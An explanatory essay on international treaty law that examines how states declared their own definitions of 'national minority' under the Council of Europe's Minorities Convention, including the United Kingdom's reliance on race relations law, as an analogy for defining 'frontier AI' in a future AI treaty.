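# Defining "frontier AI" by declaration at ratification: what the treaty term "national minority" shows

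## Why do treaties leave core terms undefined, and what can a state declare when it joins?

A treaty can create duties towards a group of people, or over a class of things, without defining the group or the class. States that join such a treaty sometimes attach a statement, here called a "scope declaration", of whom or what they take the term to cover. The clearest case is the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (the Minorities Convention), which opened for signature in 1995 and entered into force in 1998. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. The convention does not define "national minority", and a number of states supplied their own definitions when they joined. The practice is relevant to artificial intelligence because "frontier AI system", a likely core term of any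 treaty on the most capable AI, also lacks an agreed legal meaning.

### How a state joins a treaty

Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) (the Vienna Convention). A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, the first of which is signing it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, explains that an ordinary signature signals an intention to go further but does not yet make the state a party. Once it has signed, the state must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its central aims.

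The second step is ratification, the international act by which a state consents to be bound by the treaty. It is separate from approval by a national parliament, which often has to come first. The interval between signature and ratification exists partly to leave time for that approval, and it can be long. In 2016, two decades after the Minorities Convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe listed Belgium, Greece, Iceland and Luxembourg as states that had signed without ratifying. A state that never signed can usually still join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

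Ratification takes effect when the state hands a formal document to the depositary, the treaty's official custodian. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is depositary for more than 550 treaties, and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe is depositary for that organisation's treaties. Under Articles 76 and 77 of the Vienna Convention, the depositary must act impartially, check that documents are in proper form and pass them on to the other states. If a state and the depositary disagree about the depositary's performance of these duties, the matter goes to the other states. The procedure does not give the depositary power to judge a document's content, so a scope declaration can reach every party without anyone having approved it first.

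"Framework convention" has two senses, which lead to different ways of filling in an open term. In the first, described in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), an umbrella treaty sets general objectives, and later treaties called protocols turn them into specific obligations. For example, states adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987. The Minorities Convention is a framework in the second sense. According to its official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (1995), it consists mostly of objectives that each state undertakes to pursue through its own laws and policies, with some discretion over how. Each state therefore works out much of the detail alone, whereas the parties to the ozone convention work it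 out together. An early draft of the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention) was closer to the first sense. Its preamble noted that further instruments, binding or not, could supplement the treaty because of its "framework character".

### Why negotiators leave a term open

The simplest reason treaties leave core terms undefined is that states cannot agree on a definition. The Council of Europe had been discussing national minorities for more than forty years by the time the Minorities Convention opened for signature. In September 1993 its Steering Committee for Human Rights reported no consensus on what the term meant. A month later the heads of state and government, meeting in Vienna, ordered a framework convention "with minimum delay". The drafting committee began work in late January 1994, and ministers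 adopted the text on 10 November. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters found it "impossible to arrive at a definition capable of mustering general support" among the member states. The lawyer Rainer Hofmann writes that some of the treaty's other provisions are obviously compromise formulas, perhaps because the negotiators could not find wording acceptable to everyone.

A second reason is to bring in more states. A government that would refuse a treaty because of its definition may accept one with no definition. There is less direct evidence of this motive, but the law on reservations, the statements by which a state opts out of part of a treaty, reflects a similar trade-off. Pellet (2012), in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*, describes the modern rules as the result of a long effort to make participation as wide as possible while preserving a treaty's object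 and purpose. An undefined term can also widen participation without any opt-out, because each government can sign with its own reading in mind. The Minorities Convention is now in force in 38 states, according to the Council of Europe's *About the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*, but as of 2016 France, Turkey, Andorra and Monaco had neither signed nor ratified it.

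Negotiators may also leave a term undefined because they expect the facts to change. The Council of Europe's *Thematic commentary No. 4* (2016) gives this reason for the missing definition in the Minorities Convention. The commentary comes from the Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts that assesses how states apply the convention. The committee calls the omission intentional and necessary because the treaty has to fit societies with different economies and populations. It describes the treaty as a "living instrument" whose interpretation must keep up with migration and with people who have more than one identity.

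The 1995 report says that no definition could win general support "at this stage", which suggests a gap that states might fill later, while the 2016 commentary treats the gap as part of the design. The report is better evidence of what the drafters wanted because it dates from the drafting, whereas the Advisory Committee wrote the commentary after eighteen years of urging states to apply the treaty broadly. The committee could still be right about how the treaty should work today, since an omission that began as a failure to agree may turn out to be useful.

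### The three kinds of statement

States call their statements "reservations", "declarations", "understandings" or "interpretative statements", among other names. In law, what a statement is meant to do matters more than its name. The main guidance is the *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) (the ILC Guide), which is influential but does not bind states. It was produced by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works to codify and develop international law.

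Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a statement that a state makes on its own when signing, ratifying or otherwise joining a treaty, and that "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" in their application to that state. An invented example is "The Republic will not apply this Convention to minorities of fewer than 10,000 people." Guideline 1.1 of the ILC Guide keeps this definition and adds that a reservation can also change the effect of the treaty as a whole in some specific respect. This addition matters for core terms because a state that narrows "national minority" changes every article in which the term appears.

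With an interpretative declaration, by contrast, a state seeks only to "specify or clarify the meaning or scope" of a treaty or of some of its provisions (guideline 1.2). A state might declare, for example, that it understands "national minority" to include groups that share a language but not a religion. It can make such a declaration after joining under the guideline's definition. A state must make a reservation when it joins, and can add one later only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it.

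A conditional interpretative declaration falls between a reservation and an ordinary interpretative declaration. It makes a state's consent depend on a particular reading of the treaty (guideline 1.4). For example, a state might declare, "The Republic joins this Convention only on the condition that 'national minority' means a group with a historic homeland on its territory." Because the state is in effect refusing to take part on any other terms, the rules on reservations apply to such a declaration under the ILC Guide.

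Under guideline 1.3, an interpreter classifies a statement by the legal effect its author intends, reading the words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and in the light of the treaty. The statement's title is only an indication of that effect. If the treaty prohibits reservations, the interpreter presumes that the statement is not one, unless the state is trying to exclude or modify a provision.

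This method is hard to apply to an undefined term. Suppose a state declares that "national minority" covers only its own citizens. The statement merely explains the treaty if the term already excludes non-citizens, but it is a reservation if the term includes them, because it removes protection they would otherwise have. An interpreter therefore has to know whom the term covers before classifying the statement, and the negotiators left that open. The classification can matter a great deal because reservations face legal limits that simple interpretative declarations do not.

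Some treaties require a declaration from every state that joins. According to the *Treaty Handbook*, each state joining a 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict must deposit a binding declaration of the minimum age at which it allows voluntary recruitment into its armed forces, along with a description of its safeguards against forced recruitment. The parties to that protocol agreed in advance that the age may differ from state to state. The Minorities Convention has no such clause for "national minority".

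### How an undefined term gets its meaning

An undefined term still has a legal meaning, and Article 31 of the Vienna Convention gives the general rule for finding it. An interpreter reads the treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the whole text, with its preamble and any annexes, and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. It also includes any related instrument that one or more parties made at that time, if the others accepted it as related to the treaty.

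The interpreter must also take into account any subsequent agreement among the parties on the treaty's meaning, any subsequent practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails. Article 32 lets the interpreter use supplementary aids, such as the drafting history, to confirm a result or to settle a meaning that remains obscure or leads to an absurd outcome.

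The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) describe interpretation as a "single combined operation" in which each aid receives appropriate weight, so these steps do not form a strict sequence. The commission also confirms that Articles 31 and 32 reflect customary international law, so they apply even to states that never joined the Vienna Convention, which has 119 parties by the United Nations' count.

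The general rule puts some limits on what "national minority" can mean but does not fully define it. The preamble of the Minorities Convention refers to United Nations texts on minorities, but the Explanatory Report says this reference does not import any definition those texts may contain. Article 3 lets each person who belongs to a national minority choose whether to be treated as a member. The Explanatory Report ties that choice to objective criteria relevant to the person's identity, so nobody can choose arbitrarily to belong to a minority. It also says that ethnic, cultural, linguistic or religious differences do not always create a national minority.

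One state's declaration has a limited role in interpreting a treaty. It can become part of the context if the other parties accept it as an instrument related to the treaty. Later conduct carries full weight only when it establishes agreement among the parties. The International Law Commission classes the practice of one or a few parties as a supplementary aid, which an interpreter may consult but need not. The absence of a definition does not leave states free to interpret a term however they like. In its 2016 commentary, the Advisory Committee rejects as "superficial" the idea that each state alone decides the scope of the Minorities Convention, because parties must perform a treaty in good faith. The Committee does allow states a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude in deciding whom the treaty protects.

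### What would make a definition stable

A frontier AI system is, loosely, one at or near the highest current level of general capability. Suppose states made a treaty on such systems without defining the term, and each state declared its own definition when it ratified. Would those declarations give the term a stable meaning, or would the treaty end up with a different definition for each party?

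The answer depends on what "stabilise" means. Stability can be judged by four separate tests: whether the term's meaning is clear enough to apply to a real case, whether it is the same for all parties, whether the other parties and any monitoring body accept it, and whether it remains workable as the facts change.

States can each declare a clear definition and still end up with different ones. If one state declared a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and another declared 10²⁶, officials in each country could apply their own figure without much trouble. But a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the agreement only in the first country. A shared definition can also be unclear. If the treaty itself referred to "the most capable systems of the day", all parties would have the same wording, but they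 would not know exactly which models it covered.

Clarity does not guarantee acceptance. States may accept a text because it is vague, as the drafting of the Minorities Convention suggests, and they may object to a declaration even when it is clear. A monitoring body may also keep reading the treaty more broadly than the declaring state wants.

The last test tends to conflict with the first. A list of named minorities is easy to apply when a government writes it, but it goes out of date as people move. A compute threshold also goes out of date if developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, because dangerous systems can then fall below it. Looser wording lasts longer, but somebody has to decide case by case what it covers.

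A state acting alone can mainly clarify a term, at least for its own officials. It cannot make its definition common to all the parties or oblige them to accept it. If negotiators left the term undefined because they disagreed, a declaration is most likely to fail on these two points.

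## How did states define "national minority" for themselves?

The Council of Europe had used the phrase "national minority" for decades without defining it. Its main rights treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, prohibits discrimination based on "association with a national minority" but does not define the term. The explanatory report in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (2023), a collection of official texts, describes several attempts to go further. In 1961 the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, proposed a new article on minority rights. A committee of experts put the proposal aside while the European Court of Human Rights decided a Belgian dispute about the language of schooling. In 1973 the experts concluded that there was no special legal need for the article and no major legal obstacle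 to it.

### The definition that governments did not adopt

Two bodies of the Council of Europe had already written definitions by the time work on the Minorities Convention began in 1994. One was the Venice Commission, which advises states on constitutional law. Its 1991 draft treaty, reproduced in Venice Commission (2011), defined a minority as a group of nationals, smaller than the rest of the population, with different ethnic, religious or linguistic features and a will to preserve them. The commission called the definition "a delicate problem" and acknowledged that a treaty could rely on the word's usual meaning, but it chose to define the term. It limited protection to nationals partly because another treaty already dealt with migrant workers.

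The second definition was more detailed. It appeared in Recommendation 1201, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Additional protocol on the rights of minorities* (1993). Under its first article, a national minority is a group of people in a state who:

- live there and are citizens;
- have "longstanding, firm and lasting ties" with the state;
- have distinctive ethnic, cultural, religious or linguistic characteristics;
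- are "sufficiently representative", although fewer than the rest of the population of the state or of one of its regions;
- want to preserve their common identity together.

The Assembly wanted governments to adopt this text as a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. People could then have taken complaints to the court in Strasbourg, whose judges would have interpreted the definition. The draft also prohibited reservations, so no state could have adjusted the definition when it joined.

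The steering committee that reported no consensus in September 1993 had considered the text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the Venice Commission's draft and an Austrian proposal. On 31 January 1995, the day before the Minorities Convention opened for signature, the Assembly repeated its definition word for word in *Protection of the rights of national minorities* (1995), complained that governments had not followed it and called the new convention "weakly worded". According to a later Assembly text, the Committee of Ministers, in which governments sit, decided in 1996 not to act on the 1993 proposal.

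It is hard to tell how much of this resistance was to the definition itself, because the Assembly had combined it with rights that individuals could enforce in court. A government might have accepted the definition but refused the rights. At least two states, Estonia and Switzerland, later used large parts of the Assembly's wording in their own declarations.

### Criteria, lists and denials

Verdragenbank's *Framework Convention for the protection of national minorities*, the Dutch government's online record of the treaty, reproduces statements by 19 states. *The Effect of Member States' Declarations Defining "National Minorities"* (Frowein and Bank, 1999), the earliest systematic study of these statements, sorts the declarations on scope into three types. Some states set abstract criteria, some named the groups they would protect, and some said they had no national minorities.

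**Abstract criteria.** Estonia's declaration of January 1997 is closest to the Assembly's text. It covers citizens who live in Estonia, have longstanding ties with it, differ from Estonians in ethnicity, culture, religion or language, and want to preserve what they have in common. It leaves out only the condition on the group's size. Switzerland kept that condition in 1998 but adapted it to a federal country, so a group can qualify if it is smaller than the rest of the population "of the country or of a canton". German speakers in Geneva could meet this condition though most Swiss people speak German.

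Austria took its criteria from domestic law. Its 1998 declaration refers to a 1976 statute on ethnic groups and covers Austrian citizens with "non-German mother tongues" and their own ethnic cultures, whose groups "traditionally have had their home" in parts of the country. A German-speaking religious community could not qualify, whereas in Estonia a difference of religion can be enough. In its 2000 declaration, Poland took "national minorities" to mean national minorities that live in Poland and whose members are Polish citizens. This excludes foreigners but does not explain what makes a group a national minority.

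Even the detailed criteria leave much to later decisions, since words such as "longstanding" and "traditionally" do not specify a number of years. The Advisory Committee notes in the Council of Europe's 2016 commentary that Austria used a period of about 100 years in its first report under the convention. Austria later rejected a request for minority rights from Poles in the country because they had not lived there "traditionally" and without interruption. In 1993, the Venice Commission had questioned a similar rule in a Hungarian bill, which required a group to have lived in Hungary for at least a century.

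Some states named the groups the convention would cover. Denmark declared in 1997 that it "shall apply to the German minority in South Jutland", a region on the German border. Sweden's one-sentence declaration of 2000 named the Sami, Swedish Finns, Tornedalers, Roma and Jews. The Netherlands, which joined in 2005, named only the Frisians.

When Germany signed the convention in May 1995, it first declared its reasoning that, because the convention does not define "national minority", it is "up to the individual Contracting Parties to determine the groups". Slovenia used nearly the same words in 1998. Both countries then divided the protected groups into two tiers. Germany called its Danish and Sorbian citizens national minorities, and said that it would also apply the convention to Frisians and to Sinti and Roma with German citizenship, as "ethnic groups traditionally resident in Germany".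 Slovenia recognised its "autochthonous" (long-established) Italian and Hungarian minorities, and extended the convention to Roma living in the country. In both countries, the convention therefore covers more groups than those the state calls national minorities.

A list is easier to apply than a set of criteria, since an official only has to look for a name. But it may not show why the groups on it were chosen. Sweden's declaration, for example, does not mention the cut-off used in its first report, which was settlement before the twentieth century. Lists can also leave out minorities that exist in fact. The Venice Commission examined a list in Croatia's constitution and warned of legal problems for such minorities, which it thought far outweighed the political benefits of naming some groups.

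Commentators disagree about whether the declarations themselves excluded any minorities. Frowein and Bank pointed out that naming some groups can exclude the rest by implication. Their first impression in 1999, offered without a detailed study of each country, was that no declaration excluded a minority "generally recognised as such". But in *The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*, written in 2002 for the campaign group Minority Rights Group International, Phillips read Denmark's declaration as excluding every group it did not name, including Roma and the Greenlanders living in mainland Denmark. The Danish text does not contain the word "only", but Phillips's reading is the more natural one, because the declaration would have little purpose if the convention applied to other minorities anyway. Frowein and Bank's test is also weak because it does not count leaving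 out a group that lacks general recognition as an exclusion.

Liechtenstein in 1997 and Malta in 1998 declared, in the same words, that no national minorities "in the sense of the Framework Convention" existed on their territory. They asked for Articles 24 and 25 in particular, which cover monitoring and states' reports, to be read with this in mind. Each described its ratification as "an act of solidarity" with the treaty's objectives. Neither state defined "national minority", so nobody can check its claim against its own definition.

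When Luxembourg signed in 1995, it defined a national minority as a group settled in the country "for numerous generations", with Luxembourg nationality and distinctive ethnic and linguistic characteristics. It then concluded that it had none. Frowein and Bank therefore placed Luxembourg in two of their types, abstract criteria and denials of having minorities.

### Extensions, replacements and delays

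Some of the later statements do not fit neatly into the three types. Latvia joined in 2005 with a definition based on criteria, covering citizens who differ from Latvians in culture, religion or language, have "traditionally lived in Latvia for generations", feel that they belong to the Latvian state and society, and want to preserve their culture, religion or language. Alone, this definition would have left out the many former Soviet citizens in Latvia who held no country's citizenship, so Latvia added a second sentence to deal with them. This gives the convention's rights to permanent legal residents who are citizens of neither Latvia nor another state if they identify with a minority that meets the definition, "unless specific exceptions are prescribed by law".

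The extension is only partial, because Latvia does not call these residents members of a national minority and can take particular rights away from them by ordinary legislation. Even so, Latvia is the only one of the 19 states whose statement expressly gives the convention's rights to people without citizenship.

North Macedonia changed its definition after joining. Its 1997 declaration equated "national minorities" with the "nationalities" in its constitution and named the Albanian, Turkish, Vlach, Roma and Serbian minorities living on its territory. In a letter registered in June 2004, its foreign minister replaced that text, citing recent constitutional amendments. The new declaration added Bosniacs to the list. It also limited the convention to citizens, a condition the 1997 declaration had not stated, so non-citizens in the original five groups were no longer covered, at least on paper.

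Spain put its position on the treaty record in November 2016, 21 years after it ratified the convention. It said it had "consistently interpreted" the convention to mean that Spain had no national minority, and referred to a letter it had sent to the Advisory Committee's president in 2003. But it also said that the convention applies to Spanish citizens who are Roma, although they "do not constitute a national minority". The Council of Europe lists Spain's text as a "communication", but most of the others as declarations.

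When Belgium signed the convention in July 2001, it declared that its "inter-ministerial conference of foreign policy" would define the term later. According to Vlaamse Rand, a documentation service on the Flemish area around Brussels, the signature was part of a wider political bargain between Belgium's communities, and the conference has not managed to produce a definition. Belgium has still not ratified the convention.

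Defining the term is difficult for Belgium partly because French and Dutch speakers share power nationally, but one language dominates in most regions. In a 2002 opinion on Belgium, the Venice Commission argued that a group is not a minority where it is dominant or "co-dominant", meaning it runs the state on an equal footing with another group. It added that the same group could be a minority within a region. On that approach, French speakers might need protection in Flanders without being a minority in Belgium as a whole. A definition would therefore affect the balance between the country's main language communities, which helps to explain why Belgium's politicians promised one but had difficulty writing it.

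### Russia's protest

When Russia ratified the convention in August 1998, it used its own declaration to object that "none is entitled to include unilaterally" a definition of "national minority" in a reservation or declaration when the convention contains no definition. Russia added that a state would contradict the convention's purpose if it tried to exclude from its protection permanent residents who had once held citizenship and had been "arbitrarily deprived of it".

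Russia did not name any state in its protest, but Estonia was probably the main target. Nineteen months earlier, Estonia had limited the convention to its citizens, and many Russian speakers there had no Estonian citizenship after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia denied that a state could settle the convention's scope alone, but in the next sentence it announced its own view of whom the convention must cover. The two statements are consistent only if Russia was describing a limit that already followed from the treaty's purpose, and a state that defined "national minority" could say the same about its definition.

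Switzerland declared its criteria two months after the protest, and Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands, Latvia and Spain later made their own statements. According to Verdragenbank, no party has formally objected to any of the 19 states' statements. The record lists Russia's text as another declaration, not as an objection to a particular one. Russia's withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 August 2024.

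### How many states defined the term?

Of the 19 states with statements in the treaty record, 14 are current parties that say whom the convention covers. Of the other five, Belgium and Luxembourg have never ratified it, and Russia is no longer a party and did not define the term. Azerbaijan and Bulgaria are parties, but they declared only that the convention gives nobody a right to violate their territorial integrity, sovereignty or security.

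The remaining 14 are Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Malta, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The Council of Europe's *States parties to the Convention* lists 38 parties, so a little over a third have a scope declaration on the treaty record.

Published totals differ because their authors counted at different times and counted different things:

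| Count | Total | Why it differs from the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Frowein and Bank (August 1999) | 10 | Includes Luxembourg, which had only signed. Predates the statements by Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands, Latvia and Spain. |
| Phillips (2002) | 14 | Includes Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Russia. Predates the statements by the Netherlands, Latvia and Spain. |
| Advisory Committee (May 2016) | 18 | Counts reservations and declarations on other matters as well as on scope. Predates Spain's statement. |
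| Full treaty record | 19 | Includes every state with a statement of any kind. |

Phillips's total matches the current one only by coincidence, since three of the states he counted did not define the term. The Advisory Committee's figure equals the number of states in the full treaty record, leaving out Spain. Its footnotes are harder to reconcile with that figure, because they name 19 states, including four with no statement in the treaty record (Albania, Norway, Slovakia and San Marino), and omit Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Russia. The committee may have used positions that those four governments took elsewhere, for instance in their reports.

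The treaty record omits some national definitions. The Council of Europe's commentary cites Armenia, Bulgaria and Hungary as states that described the protected groups in their first reports. The United Kingdom also has no entry in the record, although it ratified with its own understanding of the term. By contrast, Finland's first report treated the existence of minorities as a question of fact that no government declaration could settle. The figure of 14 therefore covers only formal statements, and more than 14 governments have decided for themselves whom the convention protects.

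### Two people under four declarations

Citizenship is the most common condition in the 14 statements. Eight mention it: those of Austria, Estonia, Germany, Latvia, North Macedonia, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Phillips, writing about the earlier declarations, observed that neither the convention nor its explanatory report contains this requirement. The Venice Commission cautioned in 2007 that a state whose declaration does not mention citizenship may still reserve most minority rights for citizens in practice.

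An invented example shows how much depends on the wording of a declaration. Vera is a Russian speaker whose grandparents settled in the country where she lives. She is a permanent legal resident there but is stateless. Marko is a Roma citizen of the same country. His family has lived there for many generations, and he wants to keep his language and traditions. The table places both of them in each of four countries and applies only the text of that country's declaration, not how the government or the Advisory Committee has treated such people since.

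| Declaration | Vera | Marko |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark (1997) | Not covered, because she does not belong to the German minority in South Jutland | Not covered, if the declaration excludes groups it does not name |
| Estonia (1997) | Not covered, because she is not a citizen | Covered, because he meets all the criteria |
| Germany (1995, renewed 1997) | Not covered, because she is not a citizen and her group is not named | Covered, although Germany does not call Roma a national minority |
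| Latvia (2005) | Covered by the extension to non-citizens, subject to exceptions in law | Covered, if he also feels that he belongs to the Latvian state and society |

An official could fairly easily apply any of the four declarations to Vera and Marko, so the declarations make the term clearer within each country, but they do not give it a common meaning. Vera has the convention's rights in one of the four countries and Marko has them in three, though only where they live has changed.

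The reasons for excluding Vera also differ, so a change in her citizenship would have different effects in different countries. If she became an Estonian citizen, Estonia's declaration would cover her as long as she met the other criteria. Citizenship would not help her in Germany or Denmark, because her group would still not be on the list. In Latvia, she would lose the protection she has if she became a Russian citizen, because the extension applies only to people who are not citizens of any other state.

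## What did the United Kingdom actually do?

The United Kingdom signed the Minorities Convention on 1 February 1995, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on 15 January 1998. Verdragenbank lists no British reservation or declaration. But six years later, a Home Office minister described the ratification as if it had included a definition. Baroness Scotland of Asthal said in a written answer on 31 March 2004 that the government had ratified "on the understanding that its principles should apply to members of 'racial groups'", as the Race Relations Act 1976 defined them. Her answer is in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament.

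Her words suggest a formal statement attached to the ratification, like Estonia's or Austria's. The UK never deposited one. It conveyed its understanding of the term to the Council of Europe later, by other means.

### When the Council of Europe learned of the understanding

Ministers connected the convention with discrimination law from the start. In May 1995 David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, said in Hansard (1995) that the convention "accords closely" with British law and policy on non-discrimination. For that reason, he said, the government had decided in principle to ratify it, though some technical points needed more thought. When another MP asked for details in June, Douglas Hogg replied in Hansard (1995) only that the points were still under consideration. Neither minister said whether the meaning of "national minority" was one of them.

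The definition seems to have entered the parliamentary record nine months after ratification. In October 1998 the MP Andrew George asked which national minorities the Home Office had identified for the purposes of ratifying. The minister Mike O'Brien named none, answering that the term had no legal definition in the UK and that "our report will be based on the definition of racial group" in the 1976 Act (Hansard, 1998). He was describing a report the government had yet to write, not a condition it had set when it ratified. Jersey wanted the UK to extend its ratification to the island, and in May 1999 Jersey's Policy and Resources Committee told the island's parliament that the UK had not listed any groups. The committee described the link to the Act more loosely than O'Brien had, saying that the UK's approach "is guided by" it.

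The Council of Europe received the definition on 26 July 1999, eighteen months after ratification, in the UK government's *Rapport soumis par le Royaume-Uni en vertu de l’article 25, paragraphe 1* (1999). This was the first of the periodic reports that every party must submit. It says that "national minority" has no legal meaning in the UK and that it uses the 1976 Act's definition instead, but it does not say that the UK ratified on that basis. The first UK report to say so was the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Second Report Submitted by United Kingdom* (2007), nine years after ratification.

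The government may well have had the 1976 Act in mind in January 1998, given what ministers had said in 1995. But it gave its definition in a periodic report rather than a formal declaration, where other parties would have looked for one. The depositary would have sent a declaration to every party, whereas a periodic report goes to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who forwards it to the Committee of Ministers under Article 25 of the convention. Other governments could read the British definition from 1999 onward, but nobody had presented it to them as a statement about the treaty that they might want to accept or oppose.

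### How a race relations law defined the term

The 1976 Act prohibited racial discrimination in employment, education, housing and the supply of goods and services. It defined a racial group by "colour, race, nationality or ethnic or national origins", with nationality including citizenship. The Act protected everyone, so members of the majority also belonged to racial groups. The 2007 report therefore adds that the convention applies to a group only if it is a minority in the UK.

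Parliament did not explain "ethnic origins", so the courts had to. The main case is *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983). *The right to wear a turban* (Bindman, 2008) recounts that a private school refused a place to Gurinder Mandla, a Sikh boy, because he would not remove his turban. The school denied that Sikhs were a racial group. According to the law report in the Sikh Missionary Society's *Sikh Ethnicity*, the boy lost at first on the ground that Sikhs had no distinctive racial characteristics from birth.

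The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision. In a passage quoted in the case summary *Mandla (Sewa Singh) v Dowell Lee*, Lord Fraser said it would be absurd if membership of a racial group depended on scientific proof of biological features. He read "ethnic" in a cultural and historical sense. An ethnic group must regard itself as a distinct community, and other people must regard it as one too. SikhNet reproduces the two conditions he thought essential:

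- a long shared history, which the group sees as setting it apart and whose memory it keeps alive;
- a cultural tradition of its own.

Other features, such as a common language or religion, can help to identify an ethnic group but are not essential.

The courts also recognised Jews as a racial group, and in *Commission for Racial Equality v Dutton* the Court of Appeal recognised Roma as one. Scots, Welsh and Irish people qualified through their national origins, because their nations had once been independent. Groups with a strong religious identity were harder to classify. UK Human Rights Blog's *Jewish Free School policy on admissions in breach of race relations law* (2010) describes a dispute over a Jewish school's admissions test, which was based on descent through the mother. The school argued that the test came from religious law, and that the people who passed it overlapped with the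 Jewish ethnic group but were not identical to it. The Supreme Court ruled against the school, with four judges dissenting.

### Whom the British definition included and left out

Vera and Marko, the two invented people from the previous section, would both have the convention's rights in the UK. Vera, a stateless Russian speaker, would qualify through her ethnic or national origins, and Marko, a Roma citizen, would qualify under *Dutton*. Of the four declarations compared in that section, only Latvia's could cover them both.

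Other states' declarations that mention citizenship usually make it a condition of protection. Under the 1976 Act, citizenship is one of the things that can define a racial group, so French citizens living in London could qualify because they are French. The British definition also has no test of long residence. The "long shared history" in *Mandla* is the history of the group, wherever it took place. A Sikh family that moved to the UK last year could meet that condition, whereas Austria turned down its Polish community for not having lived there "traditionally".

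The definition was narrower on religion. In March 2004, answering a question from Lord Lester of Herne Hill about British Muslims, Baroness Scotland said that case law had established that Muslims were not a racial group. The convention therefore did not cover them, she said, although many Muslims belonged to ethnic minorities that it did cover. A Muslim of Pakistani descent would have the convention's rights as a member of an ethnic minority, but a white English convert to Islam would not. Estonia's declaration, by contrast, can cover citizens whose religion sets them apart.

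Lord Lester then asked whether anything in international law justified this reading. In her reply of April 2004, also in Hansard (2004), Baroness Scotland said that the government had interpreted the convention "relatively widely", since some parties protected only a few longstanding minorities. She also argued that the distinctions were not arbitrary, because they came from an Act of Parliament that the courts interpreted. In a separate answer that day, she confirmed that the convention covered Jews.

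Her argument is a good answer to any suspicion that ministers were choosing favourites, but it does not explain why a race relations statute should decide the question. Article 5 of the convention lists religion first among the essential elements of a minority's identity. The drafters acknowledged that a religious difference does not always create a national minority, but the 1976 Act excluded purely religious groups before anyone had looked at their circumstances.

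The Advisory Committee made a similar criticism while praising the British approach overall. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the United Kingdom* (2002), which the committee adopted in November 2001, "strongly welcomes the inclusive approach" but notes that Jews and Sikhs were included but Muslims were not. The committee suggested that the UK consider applying the convention to further groups article by article, so that a group might benefit from some provisions without qualifying for all of them. The government replied in 2007 that the committee had not explained how to do this without making ministers select the groups.

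In the Council of Europe's *Third Opinion on the United Kingdom* (2011), the committee warned that "over-reliance" on the racial-group test could exclude groups with legitimate claims. Muslim representatives had told it that many of them identified mainly as Muslims rather than as Pakistanis, Bangladeshis or Somalis. The committee asked the government to talk to them, and repeated the request in its fourth opinion. The government responded in its *Fifth Report submitted by the United Kingdom* (2021) that minorities do not have to be "named and recognised under the Framework Convention to benefit from support". This avoids the question of treaty rights, because a government can support a community without accepting that its members have them.

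### Recognition by ministers

The Cornish, from the far south-west of England, spent years asking the government to accept that the convention covered them. The government refused in its 1999 report, where it said that "national minority" had no legal meaning in the UK and, three paragraphs later, that the people of Cornwall were not one. In 2002 it recognised the Cornish language under a separate Council of Europe treaty on regional and minority languages, but in 2007 it again declined to bring the Cornish people under the Minorities Convention. It saw no reason to move away from the racial-group definition. It also said that UK law had no mechanism for granting a group "national minority status" and that it did not propose to create one.

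On 24 April 2014, Danny Alexander, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, granted the Cornish national minority status by announcement. According to the UK government's *Cornish granted minority status within the UK* (2014), this gave them the same standing under the convention as the Scots, the Welsh and the Irish. Alexander cited Cornwall's history, culture and language. Those grounds are close to Lord Fraser's two conditions, so a court might have reached the same result, but the government had previously presented the question as one for the courts.

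Ministers did the same for the Ulster Scots, a community in Northern Ireland with Scottish roots, on 25 May 2022. The government had promised this in New Decade, New Approach, a 2020 political agreement on restoring Northern Ireland's devolved government. It was unclear what kind of minority they would be. CAJ's *New Decade, New Approach* (2021), a paper from a Belfast human rights group, considers linguistic, ethnic and religious recognition, and the possibility of a "fudge".

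The statutory definition was of limited help because, as Willis (2020) points out in *An overview of the UK's approach to ethnic data collection*, neither the 1976 Act nor its successor applies in Northern Ireland. A separate 1997 order applies there, which broadly follows the 1976 Act but names Irish Travellers as a racial group, a question the Act had left to the courts. The UK had therefore cited a law that covered only part of the country to explain a treaty obligation that covered all of it.

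The Council of Europe's *Fifth Opinion on the United Kingdom* (2023) notes that the racial-group definition still applies and that the government has also specifically recognised the Cornish and the Ulster Scots. The committee encouraged the UK to continue its "broad and flexible approach". The UK government's *Sixth Report submitted by the United Kingdom* (2024) repeats that phrase in its only sentence on scope and does not restate the definition. The UK now protects more groups than it did in 1999, but the rule it applies is harder to identify. People whose group has neither a court ruling nor a ministerial announcement could learn more about whether they are covered from the UK's first report than from its latest.

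### A treaty term that moves with domestic law

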